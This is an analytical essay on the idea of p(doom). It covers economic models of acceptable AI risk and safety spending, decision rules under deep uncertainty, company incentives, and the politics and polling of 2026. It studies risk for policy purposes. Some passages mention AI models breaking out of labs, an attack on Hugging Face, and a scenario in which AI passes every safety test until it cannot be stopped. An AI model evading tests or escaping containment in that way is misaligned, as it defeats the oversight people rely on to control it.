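In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He says in the preface to the forum version that he had planned a second analysis that counted future generations but left it out for length. He had already shown in 2003 that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction shortens its expected future by 10,000 years, which far outweighs a ten-year delay.

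Caring more about the future can make people either more or less cautious. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones adds up everyone's welfare and keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also increase the total by making the population larger. Someone who doesn't think that more people make the world better can accept his mathematics and still reject the 91%.

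Whether a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction depends on its risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner write that it would, and this is true with log utility, where the highest acceptable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount on future welfare falls from 5% a year to 0.2%. But at their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. At that level of risk aversion, wellbeing has a ceiling, so a patient society mostly values people continuing to live, which doesn't require AI.

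Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person has the same 10% chance of dying in both cases. As Jones acknowledges, many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because if only a tenth died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. People who hold this view should accept less risk than his tables allow.

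### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, the useful question is how much to spend on making it safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

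He derives a formula for s, the share of national income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

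That is only a rough lower estimate. In his full baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These results count only people alive now. Adding a future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

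Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The level of p(doom) matters more here than in the inspection example, because Jones assumes that a given budget removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. With his other baseline values, a 0.1% risk over the decade would justify no spending. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. A government that believed them and accepted Jones's baseline would spend nothing. That might be a mistake, because in his formula the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth. If a few cheap tests could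 catch the most dangerous systems, they would be worth buying at much lower levels of risk.

It is also hard to imagine how the sums in Jones's largest estimates would be spent. The baseline 15.8% would be about $4.6 trillion a year in the United States. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and that some 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely grown, but nobody knows how such a small field would use trillions of dollars. The model makes a stronger case for a large increase in spending than for any particular budget.

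### Probabilities that depend on what people do

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the idea of a probability of doom is "badly misleading". In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that people's choices can make disaster almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated when he heard people at AI companies quote the probability fatalistically, as though their own work had no effect on it. He still takes the danger seriously and thinks superintelligence could arrive within three decades.

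Nielsen's objection is right about any single figure that someone offers as a guide to policy. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if companies race, 8% if they slow down and 3% if governments agree to halt. She thinks there is a 70% chance of a race, a 25% chance of a slowdown and a 5% chance of a halt. Her p(doom) is:

0.70 × 20% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 16%

A minister choosing between a race and a slowdown needs to compare the 20% risk of catastrophe under a race with the 8% risk under a slowdown, because the difference is how much her decision can change the risk. The overall figure of 16% doesn't help her choose, because it is partly a prediction of what she will do.

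This is a reason to ask for a separate probability for each policy, which people can give in the same way they give a p(doom). The payoff table also avoids Nielsen's problem by treating each policy separately. Its q is the chance that fast development is dangerous, which no minister can change, and its payoffs show how much harm would remain under each policy.

Even conditional probabilities can mislead if the forecaster answers the wrong question. Governments are most likely to halt AI after a terrifying accident, so if the minister imagines hearing on the news that they have done so, she may reasonably think the world is in more danger than she had thought. Her probability of doom given a halt could then be higher than her probability given a race, even if a halt always reduces the risk. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home because they are sicker to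 begin with. The minister should ask what would happen if she ordered a halt now, with everything else as it is.

A single overall figure is still useful to people who can't affect the outcome. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement, for example, might reasonably take the 16% into account.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying probabilities by losses can also give absurd results when the losses are large enough. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise of being true, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

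Arguments about extinction can work the same way. Suppose ten quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A measure that lowered p(doom) by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and a government that maximised expected lives saved would choose it over a hospital programme certain to save 5,000.

Most published p(doom) figures are nowhere near that small, as people who worry about AI often point out, but the rule uses the reduction in risk, and a single grant or regulation might lower the risk very little. Not all small reductions are suspicious. The data-centre inspections needed to lower the risk by only one in 34,000, and people fasten their seat belts against much smaller dangers on every drive, with good evidence that seat belts work. But for a reduction of one in a trillion, nobody can tell whether a measure would lower the risk by that much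 or raise it by that much, for example by driving research into secrecy.

Governments can also leave the vast numbers of future people out of their calculations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that a prominent argument for protecting future generations would require reducing existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They don't think a democratic government could adopt it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, and Jones's figures for living Americans support the same conclusion. Pascal's mugging is therefore an objection to using the distant future to justify unlimited sacrifice, but not to the inspections.

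Accelerationists face the same problem. Jones finds that, with log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. A company that promised unlimited wealth could then ask people to accept a 99.9% chance of death. Jones calls this "unappealing", and it is one reason he prefers to assume higher risk aversion, which limits how much any promise can be worth.

### Why people who fear AI keep building it

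Some people who give high probabilities run the companies that build AI. Growiec and Prettner, drawing on a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, put Amodei at 10% to 25% and Musk at 10% to 20%. They say Altman has named a figure between about 10% and 25%. These are second-hand reports of remarks in interviews, and the speakers may not all have meant extinction.

Someone who demands a ban and someone who builds a data centre may both sincerely put the probability of catastrophe at 20% but disagree about what stopping would achieve. The head of an AI company might think that if he stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead and the risk would rise from 20% to 21%. He should then keep building, even if he cares only about the public. But several companies can make this argument at once, and they can't all be the most careful.

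His interests may also differ from everyone else's. Suppose stopping would lower the risk by half a percentage point and destroy a company worth $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $17 trillion to Americans as a whole, so they should want him to stop. His share of that benefit is half a percent of $10 million, or $50,000. Even if he valued his life at a thousand times the usual figure, he would still lose more by stopping than he gained.

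Jones calls such effects on other people "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques may then fail to reduce the total risk, because they could lead someone to launch a system he would otherwise have kept switched off. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are also unusually tolerant of existential risk.

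A company head's position on limits that would also bind his rivals is a better test of what he believes than whether he stops alone, because a joint limit removes the excuse that someone else would build the system anyway. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for the industry to pace itself, which fits the probabilities they are said to hold. But someone who put the risk at 20% and expected to live another 1,400 years if all went well could still oppose a long delay.

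## What p(doom) does to public debate and lawmaking

A p(doom) can influence people who would never use it in a calculation. Critics think these numbers distract from the harm AI already does, make guesses look scientific and turn a belief into a sign of which side someone is on. People who publish the numbers often hope to make politicians take the danger seriously.

### Distraction from present harms

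In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* sets out to answer, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms, has made a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to calculations in which possible future people outweigh everyone alive today.

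They also describe how this reasoning could reach lawmakers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's benefits or immediate harms, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style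 of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than such a catastrophe whatever they had read. In the first study, the headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harms.

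In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they would expect three or four to pass the usual statistical test by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. The drop did not appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants.

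The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what members of the public worried about after reading a handful of headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, talk of extinction could still affect which research gets money and what regulators spend their time on. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't compare headlines with and without a probability, so we can't tell from their results what a p(doom) adds to a frightening story.

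Critics would need evidence that the money and time would otherwise have gone to present harms to show that institutions are distracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this step weak in several versions of the argument. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction brought hype and investment to AI, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the alarm.

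Heinrich's work in the Senate is also a poor example of distraction. He and his colleagues planned nine forums on AI, and only the eighth was about long-term risks and doomsday scenarios. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) ended even that forum by calling for guardrails against bias and misinformation as well as long-term dangers.

### False authority and vague words

Müller and Spielkamp also complain of false precision, because they think the mathematics hides how little anyone knows about the future and that powerful people find its apparent clarity appealing. They cite no experiments for this, but a p(doom) can gain authority as people repeat it.

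Hubinger's figure of over 10% for the next decade was his personal estimate. He stressed that current models posed relatively little risk and that he was worried about future superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credited the estimate to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" and changed the deadline to "this decade". That deadline came from Coxon, who gave no probability in the most widely quoted lines of his post. The summary thus combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline into a forecast that neither man had made, although the article quoted Hubinger correctly further down.

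Academics can make similar slips. Hoes and Gilardi write that people now use "p(doom)" to refer to the 5% median from a survey of machine-learning researchers, as though there were only one such number.

Hearing a number can also shift people's own guesses towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If a random number can do that, an expert's estimate of 10% probably influences people who have never thought about AI and extinction. But the experiment doesn't show how long the influence would last, or whether hearing another expert say 0.1% would undo it.

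Describing probabilities in words causes different problems. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and found that readers typically took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' interpretations were closer to the IPCC's meaning when the sentences included the numerical range beside the words.

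This supports stating p(doom) as a number, but only to make clear what the speaker believes. The IPCC bases its ranges on measurements and physical models, but a number can express a hunch just as clearly, so a speaker giving a hunch also needs to say that it is one.

If people avoid numbers, they may not notice that they disagree. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what chance they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

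AI polls have the same problem. In a September 2026 Politico survey, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added all three groups for its headline. But one person might call a 2% risk of extinction moderate, while another might say the same of a 30% risk. Without the "moderate" group, the total would be 37%.

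Company officials can also use vagueness to avoid a difficult question. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI companies to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). OpenAI still plans to build more powerful models. It might believe that the risk is far below 1%, or that it would be just as high if OpenAI stopped. Those beliefs would call for different laws, and a number would have helped the council find out which one OpenAI holds.

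### P(doom) as a badge

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that politicising existential risk from AI would make discussion of it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that stating a high p(doom) is already a way to signal commitment in AI safety circles. Neither claim comes with data, but polls offer indirect evidence on whether fear of extinction has become a party position in the United States.

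By September 2026, AI risk had not become a partisan issue. In the Politico survey, 17% of people on the right and 17% on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% on the right and 72% on the left. The two sides differed slightly more about policy: 44% on the right and 58% on the left supported a pause. That same month, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined an event calling for stronger action on AI.

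People also want to belong to groups other than political parties, and these polls don't cover the researchers and technology workers who are most likely to quote a p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's worried forecasters and sceptics hardly changed their estimates after eight weeks of argument. Group loyalty could explain that, but so could honest disagreement about how fast AI will become dangerous. To separate the two, researchers could check whether people change their p(doom) after changing friends or employers, without seeing new evidence about AI.

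After the Senate's 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios, Senator Todd Young warned against sorting the risk into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. A p(doom) should discourage such sorting because it can take any value between 0% and 100%, but it no longer helps when listeners choose a cut-off and call everyone above it a doomer.

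### Getting politicians' attention

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened that forum on 6 December 2023 by asking everyone present for their p(doom). Some refused to answer and the rest gave widely different numbers, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One participant called it "kind of surreal". Schumer later declined to give reporters his own figure.

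He did learn that some of the people he had expected to be most worried were less alarmed, though he may have learned this from the discussion and not from their numbers. None of the four conclusions he listed at the end mentioned a probability, including the one that the government should support alignment research. Nearly three years later, Congress had still not passed a law overseeing AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

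Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had a much faster effect. Dozens of members of Congress were soon promoting proposals to regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, went on the television show "The View" the next day. He recalled asking Elon Musk a year earlier for the odds that AI would destroy humanity, and thinking "holy crap" when Musk said 10–20%.

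Most of the other politicians talked about events. Representative Lori Trahan said that safety researchers were resigning and that AI models were breaking out of their labs. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders invited senators to a private briefing with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack. One policy adviser thought the resignation mattered because most politicians had never heard directly from an AI researcher. Nobody can say how much the probability contributed to the politicians' reactions, because the resignation and the recent attack were in the news at the same time.

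Opponents of new rules didn't offer a lower p(doom). Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and was worried about losing America's lead over China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic about data centres.

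Politico, Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac University polled the public in the weeks after Coxon's post. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos results, and Quinnipiac published its own in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

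| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
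| Quinnipiac | published 30 September | What should AI companies do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | reported 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The questions are paraphrased here, but the choices pollsters offered clearly affected the answers. Almost half of Politico's respondents wanted a pause when the main alternative was to continue. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, and more people chose that than stopping. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to stay ahead of China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

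These polls don't show that the warnings changed many minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about the same size, chance could produce that difference. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A year earlier, Gallup had already found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Coxon and Hubinger did change how urgently politicians talked about an issue on which most voters already favoured caution.

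### The November 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules both spent heavily on the midterm elections. Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Amodei helped fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. A related committee, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals:

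| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Primary race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races, but it gave money to many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Its best-known success was the June defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI law. It then spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

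The two groups argued mostly about who should regulate AI. Leading the Future wanted one set of federal rules in place of state laws, while supporters of stricter rules wanted states to keep the right to pass their own, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% could want federal rules because they would cover the whole country, or state rules because Congress might never act.

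One of Leading the Future's first advertisements never mentioned AI directly. It supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and praised him for "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China.

Most of the money went into primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October only 5% of direct spending by the two largest AI networks had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how much voters disliked data centres and AI.

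Data centres gave voters something local to oppose. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, though the economy, fuel prices, corruption and democracy ranked higher (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

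In August, before Coxon resigned, The Conversation's writers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on data centres, in their own words. Of these, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Extinction was not among the main reasons they gave for their views, but the survey can't show whether Coxon's warning has since added it.

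These results fit the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. To support this, the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so they have a stake in which messages campaigners use, but the evidence from voters in 2026 supports their claim about local and personal concerns.

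Extinction did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warned that their own AI could wipe out humanity. He gave no probability, and his complaint was as much about the billionaires as about the danger. Sanders and his allies also attacked the small group of very rich people who make decisions about AI.

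Even some politicians who took the industry's money moved towards regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angering voters over AI much more than they fear the industry's spending.

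## Ways to decide without one agreed probability

The minister could compare the expected values of racing, slowing down and halting if she settled on q, the probability that building AI fast is dangerous. But her advisers may disagree about q by a factor of a hundred, and there may be no way to show who is right. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. She can still choose, because some decision rules need only the payoffs. Engineers have also long controlled dangerous machines without estimating the probability that their industry will cause a global catastrophe.

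### Choosing by worst case or by regret

A minister who follows maximin picks the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. With the payoffs used earlier, the worst results are −100 for racing, −30 for slowing down and −25 for halting, so she halts.

Under minimax regret, she picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her regret is the gap between her payoff and the best payoff available in the world she turns out to live in. In the safe world, slowing down earns 7 and racing would have earned 10, so slowing down has a regret of 3. In the dangerous world, slowing down earns −30 and halting would have earned −20, the best available, so slowing down has a regret of 10. She slows down because every other policy has a largest regret above 10.

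| Policy | Worst payoff | Regret in safe world | Regret in dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Slow down | −30 | 3 | 10 | **10** |
| Halt | **−25** | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Maximin ignores how likely each world is, so by this rule she should halt even if all her advisers agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion. Her choice also depends on a small difference in scores, since she would slow down if halting scored −31 in the safe world instead of −25. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, calls decisions made by maximin "often too conservative". It also describes Iverson's 2012 use of minimax regret in a climate model where people disagreed about how much the planet would warm, how much damage this would do and how to weigh growth against the environment.

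Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, which is that an option she would never choose can change her decision. Suppose an adviser suggests an enforced worldwide halt that scores −60 in the safe world and 10 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret is 70, so she rejects it. But the best payoff available in the dangerous world has now risen from −20 to 10, which raises the largest regret of slowing down to 40. Halting unilaterally still has a largest regret of 35, so she should now do that, although she has learned nothing about AI.

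### Using a range of probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that lies between maximin and ordinary expected value. The minister lists every value of q she takes seriously, works out each policy's expected value at each one, and judges the policy by the lowest. If her range runs from 1% to 20%, racing scores −12 at worst, slowing down −0.4 and halting about −25, so she chooses to slow down.

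She should race only if the top of her range is below about 4%. If the bottom stays at 1%, she should halt only if the top is above about 86%. She therefore doesn't have to decide between an adviser who believes 5% and one who believes 70%.

She still has to decide whose opinions count. If she admits someone as worried as Roman Yampolskiy, the top of the range rises to almost 100% and she should halt. If she dismisses everyone above 3%, she should race. Leaving an adviser out means judging that his figure isn't credible, which is a judgement about probability. But it is easier than picking a single number, because most numbers in the middle lead to the same policy.

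### Precaution on both sides

Environmental treaties often invoke the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. Almost anyone can accept that, but it doesn't help a minister decide which measures are worth their cost.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might do grave harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but halting its development might deprive millions of medicines or let a hostile state take the lead. Someone who thinks the strong principle clearly favours one side has probably overlooked the dangers on the other.

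Sunstein accepts a narrower rule, close to maximin, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities and one possible outcome is far worse than the rest. Supporters of a halt can argue that AI fits this description. They still have to show that extinction is a realistic possibility, because people can imagine almost anything causing a catastrophe. For example, before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

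Kapoor and Narayanan accept some precaution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before anyone has demonstrated a harm, restricts people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. After the attack on Hugging Face, a law requiring OpenAI to isolate its agents would clearly do none of these things, while an emergency order banning every downloadable model would do all three, at least for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

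### Policies that work in many futures

RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a policy, run it through thousands of simulated futures and look for those in which it fails. They then change the policy to deal with the failures and test it again. Planners usually start instead by asking which future is most likely, then look for the best policy in it. Water managers in the American West have used robust decision-making to plan for droughts, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) draws on it in planning for AI emergencies.

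The minister's analysts could do this on a small scale. Suppose they add a third, dangerous world where slowing down now barely helps and scores −90, a regret of 70. To try to fix the policy, they add a trigger that requires companies, which are already slowing down, to halt if tests show that their safeguards are failing. In the table, this version has assumed scores of 6, −32 and −40 in the three worlds.

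| Policy | Regret in safe world | Regret where slowing helps | Regret where slowing barely helps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Slow down | 3 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Halt | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Slow down, with a trigger | 4 | 12 | 20 | **20** |

The trigger makes outcomes slightly worse in the first two scenarios and much better in the third. The analysts found it by asking how the policy could fail, without needing to estimate how likely the third scenario was.

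MIRI would want the analysis to include a fourth world, in which AI passes every test until nobody can stop it. The trigger would never go off, so the repaired policy would do as badly there as slowing down did in the third world, and halting would again have the smallest maximum regret. Analysts who leave this world out presumably think it is too unlikely to plan for. The method therefore can't settle the dispute between MIRI and its critics, but it shows that they need to argue about this fourth world.

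Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, takes a similar approach to jobs, without the simulations, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He sorts forecasters into three groups:

- The alarmed, such as Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. They are alarmed about work, not necessarily about extinction.
- The patient, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI to displace and assist workers over several decades.
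- The excited, such as Andreessen, expect AI to create more work than it removes.

Tawil recommends two policies that he thinks make sense whichever group is right. One is to collect better data, because the main federal survey records whether firms use AI but not how much. The other is to run small trials of training and of wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. Research suggests that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Training is harder to design, because technical courses have tended to raise wages more than courses in sales or services, but technical jobs are among those most exposed to AI.

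Tawil says he kept these proposals modest so they would hold up in every scenario, and admits that they lean towards the patient group. If the alarmed are right, a trial with a few thousand workers won't do much for millions of unemployed people. He therefore wants researchers to agree in advance on thresholds that would trigger stronger action, but he doesn't propose any. A two-point rise in unemployment among office workers could come from an ordinary recession, while waiting for a ten-point rise might leave too little time to prepare. Anyone choosing between those triggers has to consider how likely a collapse is and how much harm a false alarm would do.

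### Limits on smaller risks

People can also replace a single probability of catastrophe with many narrower probabilities that are easier to check. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth, a standard known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

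Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers build a risk model that traces how failing parts could lead to a crash. Suppose an aircraft has three control systems and can land with any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can measure how often one system fails, but they also have to look for faults that would disable all three, such as a mistake by a mechanic who services them all. If such a fault happened once in a million hours, the aircraft would be a thousand times more dangerous than the rule allows.

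By these standards, even fairly low estimates of extinction risk look high. A p(doom) of 10% over the next century means an average risk of about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the level that British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 means about one in 20,000 a year, within the range where a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing the risk. AI might bring much larger benefits than a power station, which could justify a looser limit. The comparison also relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

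Koessler and colleagues therefore propose setting risk thresholds for particular kinds of harm, instead of having a company compare its p(doom) with a limit and act on the result. The next steps are to model how AI could cause that harm and use the models to find the level of ability at which a system would become too dangerous without extra safeguards. That level becomes a capability threshold, which testers can check directly.

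Suppose a government decides that a new AI model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Intelligence agencies think five groups a year will attempt one, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If a model that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work raised each group's chance to one in 10,000, it would add:

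5 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.00045

That is four and a half times the limit. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten groups from getting this help would reduce it to 0.000045, below the limit. The government could then set the capability threshold at the ability to guide beginners, and require safeguards at least that strong for any model that reached it.

Every number in this example is open to challenge, and with 50 groups instead of five, the safeguards would no longer be enough. But people can investigate how many groups are trying and run trials to see how much a model helps beginners. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing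 it, so that no single person controls the final estimate.

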